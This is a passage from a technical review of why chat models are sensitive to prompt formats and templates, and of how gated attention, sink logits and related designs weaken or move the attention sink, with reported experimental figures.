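Some of the remaining sensitivity comes from prompts that never say what the task is. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten minimal prompts, which contain only the text and a cue for the answer, with ten that state the task and list the possible answers. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 51% with the minimal prompts and 69% with the detailed ones, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 20.7 points to 0.7. The minimal prompts did almost as well when they included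 two worked examples for each possible answer, averaging 67% with a standard deviation of 2.4.

The detailed prompts did not always help. On news classification, models often did worse with them when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers.

If a prompt does not state the task, its layout is one of the few clues to what the user wants. Changing the layout can then change the most reasonable reading of the prompt, so a different answer does not clearly show that the model is brittle. This argument applies less to the results on separators, where the examples showed what the task was.

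### Formats that are rare in training

A model may handle an unusual format badly because it has seen few texts like it. The most direct way to test this is to change the training data and keep the evaluation the same. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on conversations with randomly varied separators, but the model stayed just as sensitive to the choice of separator. They suspect this is because the training conversations contained no worked examples, so the model was never trained to use the separators as the evaluation requires.

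Sadrieh trained models on several phrasings of each instruction. Simply mixing the phrasings raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation on individual questions. This may be partly because different phrasings produce conflicting weight updates. For 57% of the trainable weights, at least two phrasings produced updates of opposite sign, and averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

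One of Sadrieh's methods keeps only the updates that have the same sign as the majority. If three phrasings would change a weight by +3, +2 and −4, the ordinary average is +0.33. The method discards the −4 and averages the other two, which gives +2.5. When all of the model's weights were trainable, this method and a variant that drops some updates at random nearly halved the variation on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy.

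Exposure to varied prompts can therefore reduce sensitivity, but the result depends on how the model learns from them. None of these methods targets the attention sink.

### Template tokens and the assistant's behaviour

Post-training teaches a chat model to behave as an assistant in conversations that contain certain role markers. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced part of this behaviour to the markers themselves. They compared Gemma-2-2B with its chat version by breaking down both models' internal vectors into a common set of features. Of the features specific to the chat model, 40% activated mainly on template tokens.

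They then built a hybrid by feeding middle-layer vectors from the base model into the later layers of the chat model. The hybrid's predictions differed from the real chat model's, especially at the start of a response. When they restored the chat model's own vectors only at the template tokens, the difference over the first nine tokens of the response fell by about half. A wrong or missing template removes the positions where the model stores much of this information.

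Adding the template can also make a model less sensitive to other differences between prompts. Pecher and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU with the minimal prompts. When the model wrote out its answers, it averaged 39% without a chat template, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, and 69% with one, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The template made almost no difference when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers instead. The template's markers apparently led the model to give an answer, though not necessarily as the first token.

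Other studies trained models with one template and tested them with another. *CrisisSense-LLM* (2024), which fine-tuned Llama models to classify social media posts about disasters, reports a significant loss of accuracy when the test template differed from the training template. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), further training without the chat template made chat models much worse at following instructions, so the researchers wrapped every training sentence in the template.

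A mismatch can also be useful. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, studied chat models that become less safe when fine-tuned for a harmless purpose such as solving mathematics problems. The models produced far fewer unsafe responses if the developer left the safety instructions out during fine-tuning and added them back for use. This is likely because fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour mainly under the template it used.

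A model can score higher on a test with a different template from its official one. *CaLLM* (2026) ran a Gemma 3 model with its own chat template and with Alpaca, a plain-text format for instructions. The average score on one set of tasks was 0.31 with Alpaca and 0.21 with the official template, while the two scores were about equal on another set. The official template lowered scores most on tasks that need strictly structured output, such as code completion, where a chattier response would score badly even if it contained the right answer.

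### Labels and the order of answers

A prompt can make a model favour one answer before it has read the question. To measure this, a tester can replace the question with something empty, such as "N/A", because any preference that remains must come from the rest of the prompt. Sadrieh describes a correction based on this test, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. Suppose that a prompt for film reviews gives "positive" a probability of 70% when the review is "N/A", and 60% for a real review. Dividing each probability by its value in the empty prompt gives

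$$\text{positive: } \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.86, \qquad \text{negative: } \frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 1.33$$

and rescaling these to add up to one makes "negative" the more likely answer, at 61%. Testers can measure a preference for an option's letter or position in a similar way, by shuffling the options and keeping their content the same.

This correction does not fix every case. In Pecher and colleagues' test with minimal prompts on MMLU, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average only from 51% to 52%.

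Liu traced a stronger bias inside the model, using prompts in which all eight worked examples had the same label. In Pythia-1B, the probability of the correct answer was 4.8% with these prompts and 44.3% with balanced labels. Liu then replaced the attention outputs of three layers in the identical-label run with those from the balanced-label run, which raised the probability to 43.1%. Most of the other layers had little effect on their own.

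In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers almost always contained the correct answer, regardless of the examples' labels. When all the examples had the same label, later layers replaced the correct answer with that label. Using a chat template reduced this bias in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but an 18-point gap remained.

### The same words in different tokens

Tokenizers often treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so adding or removing a barely noticeable space can change the tokens around it. In one of Sclar and colleagues' tasks, adding a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" raised accuracy from 8% to 64% when they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. When they scored answers by matching the text of the response, almost the same edit lowered accuracy from 55% to 25%.

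The end of the prompt may be especially sensitive. If the tokenizer usually encodes an answer and the space before it as a single token, a prompt that already ends with a space requires a different token for the answer. This would affect the probabilities of the expected answers without changing the model's knowledge.

But these edits also change the visible layout, so they don't isolate the effect of tokenization. A test could isolate it by keeping every character the same and changing only how the text is split into tokens, for example by feeding the model "answer" once as a single token and once as "ans" and "wer".

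The number of tokens seems to matter less than which tokens they are. Mehta padded the prompts with spaces until they had equal numbers of characters, but token counts still differed slightly between wrappers. Among cases where the token counts differed by at most 5%, the average gap between wrappers was still 39 points.

### The content and position of a system prompt

A system prompt is meant to change the answers, so a test of its layout or position has to keep the instructions the same. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 study that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same system prompts written in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. No format was best in every case, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to the format but still affected by it.

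*SCOPE* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes guidelines for itself as it works. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, the agent solved 32.7% of tasks without guidelines, 41.2% with the guidelines in the user's message and 46.1% with them in the system prompt. The guidelines clearly helped. The effect of their position is less certain, because the agent solved 68 of 165 tasks with them in the user's message and 76 with them in the system prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent also writes the guidelines during the run, so their text may not have been identical in both positions.

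The agent's behaviour changed more than its score. When the guidelines were in the system prompt, it made 1,461 errors, compared with 1,000 when they were in the user's message, and it reached the step limit more often. The researchers suggest that it followed instructions in the user's message too strictly and gave up early.

*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) uses a cleaner design, moving an unchanged block of examples between the system prompt and the user's message. It measures the change in accuracy and the share of answers that change, so it can detect changes that cancel out in the average accuracy.

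An instruction's position within the system prompt can also matter. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) fine-tuned models to treat the system prompt as instructions and the user's text as material to work on. The system prompts in training contained only the key instruction, so it always came near the start of the input. When unimportant text came before the instruction, the models often failed to keep the two roles apart, but the same text after the instruction did much less harm. The models had apparently learned to treat the text closest to the start of the input as the instruction, rather than what the role markers mean.

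The training data are enough to explain why the models would learn this shortcut, and the beginning-of-text token is the same in both versions. The result therefore need not be an effect of the attention sink, even though it depends on the distance from that token.

### How the sink could contribute

Changing the template can change the first token of the input. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists templates for five chat models. Qwen2.5's starts with a special marker, while DeepSeek-7B-Chat's is plain text that starts with the word "User". If the tokenizer doesn't add a BOS token in front, a model that receives another model's template has a different token as its sink.

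Even a small change in the sink could affect many heads at once. In the earlier worked example, the first token's score of 5 left three ordinary tokens, each with a score of 0, only 2.0% of the attention. If a new first token has a score of only 4, they get

$$\frac{3}{3 + e^4} \approx 5.2\%$$

and the head adds 2.6 times as much to the residual stream. A head that is focused on a relevant token with a score of 10 would hardly change. A new first token could therefore make many inactive heads slightly active in every layer that has a sink, and the effects could add up.

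In Llama and Qwen models, this effect is probably small, because almost any first token gets nearly the same key. It could be larger in models that depend on a particular BOS token, such as Gemma. This is another reason to be cautious about the Gemma 3 comparison in *CaLLM*, which is evidence about role markers only if both versions of the prompt began with the BOS token.

Many of the large effects in this section cannot come from an altered first token. The edits came after the start of the user's message in the separator experiment and after the start of the task instruction in FormatSpread. They could not affect the first token, yet accuracy moved by tens of points.

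Two studies give weaker evidence against a disruption that begins in the early layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) measured how well each layer separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. Replacing the Alpaca template with each model's own template barely changed the results. Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from a model's internal vectors, and found that the results for vague and detailed prompts differed mainly in the final layers. This evidence is weaker because it shows that the information was present, but not that the model was using it normally.

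To separate the possible causes, a tester could change one part of the template at a time:

| Change | First token's keys and values | A large effect would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Replace only the first token | Different | The sink, or information in that token |
| Replace the role markers but keep the first token | Same | What the model has learned about the markers |
| Add a system message to a Qwen3 prompt | Same | The message, or the markers around it |

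The last test works because the Qwen3 template starts with the same marker whether or not there is a system message. The template also adds no default system message, as *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) notes.

The first test leaves two explanations, which a tester could distinguish by intervening inside the model. One way is to run a prompt with the new first token but the old token's keys, then run it again with the old token's values instead. If the keys alone restored the original answers, the cause would be a change in how much attention the sink attracts. If only the values restored them, the model must have been using information from the token.

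None of these tests rules out a subtler route, in which an edit later in the prompt changes how much attention other tokens give to an unchanged sink. Su and colleagues found that a good separator directs the model to the right place. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to look up an entry in a list, using a line break instead of a space made the correct entry 25% more influential. But they measured influence by removing tokens and seeing how the output changed, so the result does not show whether the extra attention came from the sink or from the other entries. A simple first check would be to record the first-token attention share for each of the 30 separators. If the share were the same for good and bad separators in every head, this route could not explain the difference in accuracy.

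## Gated attention: how it weakens the sink and what remains of it

Gated attention lets a head shrink its output directly when that output isn't useful, instead of relying on a sink. In experiments at Alibaba, this cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate must meet certain conditions to have this large an effect, and even then a special token placed in the text can receive more attention than any other token.

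### How the gate works

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared about 30 ways of adding a gate to a transformer. The best place was directly after each head has formed its weighted sum of values, $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The gated output is

$$y_i' = y_i \odot \sigma(x_i W), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current token's normalized vector, which the head also uses to compute its query. Each head has its own learned matrix $W$, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the elementwise version, each entry of the head's output has its own factor, while in the headwise version a single factor scales the whole output. In a model with 15 billion parameters, elementwise gates add 201 million parameters and headwise gates add only 1.6 million. The gates slowed the models by less than 2%.

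In the earlier example, the sink reduced the head's output from $0.333\,(v_2+v_3+v_4)$ to about $0.0066\,(v_2+v_3+v_4)$. A gate can do the same without a sink. If $x_i W$ is −3.9, the gate is about 0.02 and the gated output is $0.0067\,(v_2+v_3+v_4)$, nearly the same as with the sink.

With gating, the attention weights still sum to one, which is the constraint that made the sink useful. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, explains that the gate acts after the softmax and doesn't change the weights. A head no longer needs a sink because it can spread its attention over irrelevant tokens and use the gate to discard the result. Measurements by Qiu and colleagues fit this description. In their gated model, the average magnitude of the attention output was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, and the latter was close to the magnitude in a model without gates.

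Multiplying a trained model's attention outputs by a gate would therefore not remove the sink from the layer where the gate acts. The first token loses attention during training, because the heads no longer benefit from attending to it.

The gate also depends on different information than the sink does. A head with a sink shifts its attention to a relevant token as soon as one appears. The gate is computed only from the current token's vector, so it can open for a relevant earlier token only if a previous layer has already added information about that token to the vector. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer, where no previous layer could have done this. A gate alone could not detect whether the previous token was an apostrophe, so the head would still need somewhere to put its attention.

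### Which gates weaken the sink

Qiu and colleagues trained a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token, to find out what matters about the gate. Each model had 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers, and the MMLU column gives the percentage of exam questions answered correctly.

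| Gate | First-token attention share | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| **Elementwise, separate for each head** | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| **One factor per head** | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 | 60.1 |
| **Elementwise, shared by all heads** | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1 |
| **Elementwise, on the values** | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2 |
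| **Same for every input** | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 | 59.0 |
| **Elementwise, limited to 0.5–1** | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 | 60.1 |

The worked example suggests why the last four designs fall short. Its head has to shrink its output about fiftyfold for some tokens and leave it almost intact for others. A gate that never goes below 0.5 can only halve the output. A gate that ignores the input would have to stay small for every token, which would also suppress the output where it is needed. A gate shared by all heads cannot close for one head while staying open for another. A gate on the values scales an earlier token's value by the same factor for every later token, so it cannot suppress the head's output for one token and leave it intact for the next.

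Qiu and colleagues' figures show that the shared gate and the value gate reduce attention to the first token from 47% to about 30%, although they write that these gates do not reduce it. An imperfect gate therefore seems to replace part of the sink.

The best gate does not remove the sink completely either, since the first token still receives 4.8% of the attention. If each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token would receive about 0.2% on average in a text of 4,096 tokens, the length of the training texts. If the test texts were about as long, 4.8% is still a clear preference, although far weaker than before. In layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, the share fell from 83% to 4%.

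More training does not seem to bring the sink back. The sink tends to strengthen in ordinary models as training continues, but Qiu and colleagues found no significant sink in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, almost nine times as many as for the models in the table.

### Better predictions for other reasons

The gated models also predict text better, but this is weak evidence that the sink was harmful. The value gate achieved almost 80% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, even though the first token still received 30% of the attention.

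Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the gate's position between the value and output matrices. A standard head multiplies each token's vector by these two matrices in turn, with only a weighted average in between, so they are equivalent to a single matrix. This limits what the head can compute. A gate between the matrices breaks the equivalence, as does normalizing each head's output. Normalization alone lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.85 with almost no extra parameters. Gates on the queries, on the keys or after the output matrix are not between the two matrices, and they left perplexity between 5.98 and 6.02.

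Extra capacity is a poor explanation for the improvement. Adding 400 million parameters in feed-forward networks lowered perplexity only to 5.96, a smaller drop than the headwise gate achieved with 1.6 million.

The gate also makes training more stable. Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. At a high learning rate, training failed without the gate, but the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.08. The ungated model reached 7.36 at a lower rate. The gate also reduces massive activations, which may improve stability because very large values cause rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. But this is probably not the whole reason. When the researchers capped the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers at 300 or at 100, training without a gate still failed.

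### The replication

In their 7-billion-parameter models, Sun and colleagues varied both the number of gates and the information that the gates used:

| Gate computed from | Number of gates | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No gate** | – | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| **Current token's vector** | One per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| **Current token's vector** | One per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
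| **Current token's vector** | One for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| **Token embedding** | – | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |
| **Position** | – | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| **Nothing (a learned constant)** | One per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |

A channel is one entry of the output vector, so the second row corresponds to the elementwise gate. Both groups found that a gate weakens the sink most when it depends on the current token's vector and can differ between heads. A gate computed from the token embedding, which identifies the current word but not its context, left the sink rate at 31%. A first-layer gate never has more information than this, so the result supports the point about the apostrophe head.

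The sink rate in this table counts any token in the first half of a 64-token text that receives more than 30% of a head's attention on average. The heads therefore hadn't moved an equally strong sink from the first token to another early one. The rate does not count a token that receives only 10% or 20%.

Gating shrank the sink about as much in these models as in those of Qiu and colleagues, but it hardly changed perplexity, which clearly improved in the latter. One possible reason is that in Qiu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, 32 heads shared only four sets of keys and values. They note that such sharing restricts what the value and output matrices can compute together, so a gate between the two may help more in those models.

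### How the gate shrinks the sink's contribution

A gate multiplies everything in a head's output, so it is not obvious why it should weaken the sink in particular. Kim and colleagues start from the fact that a sink adds the same vector to many tokens. Token $i$ receives $a_{i1} v_1$ from the first token, and only the size of this contribution differs between tokens. With one gate $g_i$ per token, the contribution becomes $g_i\,a_{i1} v_1$, and the fraction of its total squared size that remains is

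$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i g_i^2\, a_{i1}^2}{\sum_i a_{i1}^2}$$

In the four-token head used to compare the two sink measures, the first token received weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. If the gate is 0.1 for the first three tokens and 1 for the last, about 20% of the sink's contribution remains, nearly all of it at the last token. If the gate is 0.1 for all four tokens, 1% remains.

Because no gate exceeds 1, $\alpha$ cannot either. But this holds for any shared pattern in the output, whether or not a sink causes it, so the formula does not show that gates target sinks. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do in one of the gated models that Qiu's group released, which has about a billion parameters. They compared the patterns most closely aligned with the heavily attended tokens to those least aligned. The gate kept 4.7% of the squared size of the first group and 4.4% of the second, so it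 did not selectively suppress the patterns aligned with those tokens.

A difference between sink-aligned patterns and the others appeared only after they rescaled every feature of the output to have the same variance across tokens. The gate then kept 74% of the strength of the sink-aligned patterns and 95% of the others. When they replaced each token's separate gate factors with their average, it kept 96% and 99%. The gate therefore weakens sink patterns more than others, mainly by scaling features differently, but this effect is modest compared with how much it shrinks the output overall.

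Kim and colleagues also trained 410-million-parameter Pythia models with and without a gate, and measured how varied the tokens' attention outputs were on 16 texts of 512 tokens each. They used the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the outputs. It rose from 89 without the gate to 153 with it. The strongest pattern fell from 18 to 12 times the level expected from random noise. In an idealized model, a strong enough gate makes a sink's pattern indistinguishable from noise. Real outputs still have strong patterns with the gate, though not all of them come from sinks.

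Another test by Kim and colleagues shows how an ungated model achieves a similar effect. They kept the attention weights but shuffled the value vectors among tokens, so a sink usually got the value of an ordinary token. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the strongest pattern in the outputs followed the sinks. Shuffling raised this score from 0.06 to 0.20 in the ungated model, and from 0.22 to 0.51 in the gated model before its gate acted. They conclude that the pattern does not depend on a special value vector at the sink. The increase also fits the no-op account, because it suggests that a sink's own value normally keeps its contribution small.

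### How the gate changes training

The gate also affects the gradients during training. When many tokens attend to the first token, they all send gradients back to its value vector. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output for token $t$, the first value receives

$$\nabla_{v_1} \mathcal{L} = \sum_t a_{t1}\, g_t\, \delta_t$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and each gives the first token 80% of its attention. Without a gate, the attention weights on the first token add up to 800. The average total per token is 1, because each token distributes a total attention of 1. The first token's value can therefore receive a far larger gradient than any other. If every gate is 0.02, each weight's contribution to that gradient is multiplied by 0.02, so the total falls from 800 to 16 even though the attention weights are the same.

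In the 410-million-parameter models, the gate reduced the gradient on the first token's value from 25 times the average for other tokens to 6 times. Part of this reduction occurs because the gated model puts less attention weight on the first token. To isolate the gate's direct effect, Kim and colleagues took the billion-parameter gated model from Qiu's group, kept its attention weights and the gradients $\delta_t$ fixed, and calculated the gradient on the first value with and without the factors $g_t$. The gradient was much smaller with these factors across the layers.

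This might explain why gated models have smaller massive activations. Kim and colleagues build on Chen and Yao's proposal that concentrated gradients cause massive activations. Normalization divides a vector by its size, so the gradient passing back through normalization shrinks as the vector grows. If a token receives large gradients, a very long vector can therefore reduce them. During training, the largest activation, averaged over layers, grew from 9 to 320 in the ungated Pythia model but never exceeded 70 in the gated one.

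The proposal would also help explain why the value gate in Qiu and colleagues' table reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left a sizeable sink. A gate on the first token's value can weaken the gradient that reaches that token, even if later tokens still attend to it. But the experiments show only that the sink, the concentrated gradient and the massive activations shrink together. Kim and colleagues describe their gradient result as local, because a gate also changes what the model learns and need not make every gradient smaller.

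### The inserted end-of-sequence token

Measures of attention to the first token cannot show whether a weaker sink has formed elsewhere. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced a single token of a text with an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a document. They placed it at the start, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

They then looked for the strongest sink, the token that received the most attention on average from the tokens able to attend to it. They left out the last eighth of the text because too few tokens follow those positions to give a reliable average. The table shows how often the inserted token was the strongest sink and how much attention it received. The first row has no inserted token, so its figures are for the ordinary first token.

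| Inserted token | Strongest sink, no gate | Strongest sink, gate | Attention, no gate | Attention, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 58% | 17% | 13.0% | 1.5% |
| **At the start** | 93% | 71% | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| **A quarter of the way through** | 88% | 75% | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| **Halfway through** | 91% | 89% | 19.9% | 5.5% |
| **Three quarters of the way through** | 95% | 99% | 23.7% | 8.6% |

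The inserted token was the strongest sink in 71–99% of the evaluations with a gate, compared with 88–95% without one. The gate reduced the attention the token received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4, and the concentration of gradients on its value by a factor of 2.5 to 3.8. Kim and colleagues conclude that gating weakens the sink but leaves its location largely unchanged.

That is true of the inserted token, but in the first row, where there was no special token, the first position was the strongest sink in most evaluations of the ungated model and in only 17% of those with a gate. If these texts had 512 tokens, as in most of the group's measurements, evenly spread attention would give the first token about 1.3% on average. The gated model gave it 1.5%. An even spread would give a token halfway through about 0.3%, but the inserted token received 5.5%. Gating therefore seems to remove most of the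 preference for the first position but leave a weaker preference for the special token.

The same preference appears without any replacement. When Kim and colleagues trained models on documents separated by end-of-sequence tokens, those tokens made up 58% of the most heavily attended tokens outside the first position in the ungated model and 71% in the gated model.

But a high attention weight matters less in a gated model. When a head's gate is nearly closed, its attention weights have almost no effect on the output, so training does little to change them. Some of the attention to the inserted token may come from such heads. Multiplying each weight by the gate and by the size of the value vector would give a better estimate of the token's contribution.

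The result matters for chat models because their templates contain many special tokens. A gated chat model could have weak sinks at its turn markers even if its first token gets little attention. The experiment did not test this, since it used only the end-of-sequence token. It also did not measure whether moving the token changed the models' predictions.

### Which models use gated attention

Alibaba adopted the gate soon after the experiments. Qiu and colleagues report that the Qwen3-Next models, released in September 2025, use the version that worked best. According to *Qwen3.5*, a Hugging Face post about the next generation, the gate helps eliminate sinks and massive activations and makes large-scale training more stable. Outside Alibaba, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) lists gated attention among the features of a 400-billion-parameter model.

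The design has since become common. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* collects the published designs of recent models, and eight of its 11 entries dated between 2 and 23 November 2026 list gated attention, including those for Tencent's Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* also records it in Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026. The gallery's entries for GLM-5.4 and for Mistral's trillion-parameter model from October 2026 list no gate on the attention output.

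These models differ in how many of their layers use gated softmax attention:

| Model | Layers with gated softmax attention | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Next 80B** | 12 | 36 |
| **Qwen3.5 397B** | 15 | 45 |
| **Kimi K3** | 24 | 69 |
| **Trinity Large** | 60 | 0 |
| **Muse Spark Open** | 62 | 0 |
| **Tencent Hy4** | 78 | 0 |

The other layers in the Qwen and Kimi models use forms of linear attention, which keep a running summary of the text instead of computing a softmax over all earlier tokens, so the constraint that attention weights sum to one doesn't apply there. If Qwen3.5 were less sensitive to its prompt than an older Qwen model, the cause could be the linear layers or differences in the training data rather than the gate.

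New releases may change the design again. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as using the latest Qwen architecture. Researchers using it to study gating would first need to check whether it keeps the gate. The small models that Qiu and colleagues released are better for isolating the gate's effect because they include a gated model and an ungated counterpart.

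## Other ways to remove or relocate the sink

Gated attention leaves the attention weights alone and shrinks a head's output afterwards. Other methods change the softmax so the weights don't have to sum to one, give the model a more reliable sink, or modify a trained model. Some match gated attention on benchmarks, including one that makes the sink much stronger.

### Attention weights that add up to less than one

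In a 2023 essay called *Attention Is Off By One*, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax. The extra term takes a share of the total but belongs to no token, so the weights on the actual tokens can add up to less than one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models replace the 1 with a term that each head learns, the learned sink logit. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, give the formula. If $z_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $s$ is the sink logit, the weight on token $j$ is

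$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Setting $s$ to 0 gives Miller's version.

Suppose the head in the worked example has lost its first token, and each of the three remaining tokens has a score of 0. With $s = 5$, each gets $1/(148.4 + 3)$, or 0.66% of the attention, and the other 98% goes to no token. Each of the three got the same share when the first token was present with a score of 5.

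Miller's version can produce the same weights if the head lowers all its scores by 5. Ordinary softmax cannot, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves its weights unchanged. Sigmoid attention drops the denominator. It computes each weight by applying $\sigma$, the function that gated attention uses for its gates, to the token's score, so no token's weight depends on any other token. The table compares these designs in the worked head without its first token. In the last column, the third token's original score is 10.

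| Design | Each token's weight, none relevant | Third token's weight when relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary softmax** | 33% | 99.99% |
| **Sink logit of 5** | 0.66% | 99.3% |
| **Added 1, all scores lowered by 5** | 0.66% | 99.3% |
| **Sigmoid, all scores lowered by 5** | 0.67% | 99.3% |

Experiments with sigmoid attention show how much of the sink comes from the requirement that attention weights add up to one. In the 60-million-parameter models of Gu and colleagues, sigmoid attention reduced the sink rate from 18% to 0.4%, and the loss fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again added up to one, the sink rate was 30%. At a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without this division reduced the sink rate from 45% to 2.5%, but the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07).

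Softpick, a related design, gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero and doesn't force the rest to add up to one. Su and colleagues report in their survey that Softpick brought the sink rate to 0% in models with 340 million parameters. They also describe a test of the added 1 in a later paper, *From Attention to Activation*, where the first token's share of attention fell from 65% to 3.3%.

The sink logit is closely related to gated attention. Fu and colleagues show that it has the same effect as computing ordinary softmax attention and then multiplying the output by

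$$g = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_k e^{z_k} - s\Big)$$

This is the implicit gate that a first token with a value of zero provides, with $s$ in place of that token's score. Modified softmax functions often don't work with the fast programs for computing attention. But those programs already calculate the logarithm in this formula, so a developer can run ordinary attention and apply the factor afterwards.

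The sink logit has no value vector, so it can replace the first token only if the model doesn't need that token's value. Fu and colleagues tested this in existing language models by setting the first token's value vectors to zero, and performance hardly changed.

However, a sink logit is less flexible than a first token. The first token's score depends on the query, so a head can set a higher threshold for some tokens than for others, while the sink logit is the same for every query and text length. With $s = 5$, three irrelevant tokens with a score of 0 get 2% of the attention between them, but 1,000 such tokens get 87%. A sink logit of 10.8 would keep their share at 2%, but a relevant token with a score of 10 would then get only 31%. The head can avoid this problem by learning to give irrelevant tokens lower scores. Sigmoid attention has a similar difficulty with long texts. The weights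 of 1,000 irrelevant tokens, at 0.67% each, would add up to 6.7, far more than one.

### Sink logits in larger models

Fu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with ordinary attention, a sink logit or a gate. These are their average scores on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming:

| Parameters | Ordinary attention | Sink logit | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
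| **0.6 billion** | 39.5 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| **1 billion** | 42.6 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| **2 billion** | 45.5 | 46.4 | 46.3 |

Both alternatives did better than ordinary attention at every size, but by less than a point. At a billion parameters, the model with a sink logit would have done worse than the ordinary model if one test of yes-or-no questions were left out. On that test, the model with a sink logit scored 58% and the ordinary model 47%, while guessing would get about half right.

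Fu and colleagues suggest that the sink limits what ordinary heads can express, because queries must stay close to the first token's key while other keys stay away from it. Their two-dimensional plots of queries and keys fit this description, and models with a sink logit or a gate lack the pattern. But the plots do not show that this difference caused the higher scores.

The sink logit does not always replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the Chinese company MiniMax with a design in which each token attends to a small selection of earlier text. In the full-size model, a small added network picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens. It learned to pick the opening block in all layers and heads without being forced to, which shows how strongly these models favour the first token.

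Lai and colleagues then added a GPT-OSS-style sink logit to each head of a test model with 10.5 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active for each token. The logit absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but in several others it received little and the first token remained the dominant sink. Perplexity on tasks for AI agents did not consistently improve. They left the sink logit out of their final recipe because it made the model more complicated without fully removing the sink.

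Fu and colleagues report a similar result for DeepSeek-V4, which has a sink logit but can still give substantial attention to the first token.

One possible reason is that the sink logit's threshold is fixed. When Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned key, whose score does vary with the query, the sink left the first token completely. But Miller's added 1 is just as fixed as a sink logit, and it removed most of the sink in the test that the survey describes. Model size could also matter, because Gu and colleagues' models were tiny compared with MiniMax's. Or each head may need only one place for its spare attention and keep using whichever option becomes useful first during training. Training a large model once with learned keys and once with sink logits would help separate these explanations.

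These results also make sinks harder to measure. In a model with a sink logit, both the logit and the first token can absorb attention, so measuring either share alone can miss part of the sink. Fu and colleagues recommend counting every component that receives high attention and has a small value vector. They note that gated models may also need this method, because a head can have both an explicit gate and a sink.

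### A dedicated sink token

Xiao and colleagues proposed adding a learned token to the start of every training text to serve as the sink. When Gu and colleagues tried this in their small models, 74% of heads had a sink on the added token and none had one on the first ordinary token. The loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 without the added token.

Like a BOS token, the added token should let the first word of the text keep its content. The design moves massive activations to the added token rather than removing them.

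The model also comes to depend on the new token. When Gu and colleagues removed it from a trained model, no sink formed on the first ordinary token and performance dropped significantly. The same happened when they removed learned keys and values from inside the heads. But learned keys and values are part of the model's weights, so they are present whenever the model runs, whereas the software has to add a sink token to every input. A sink token therefore has much the same weakness as a BOS token that started every training text.

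### Helping the sink form sooner

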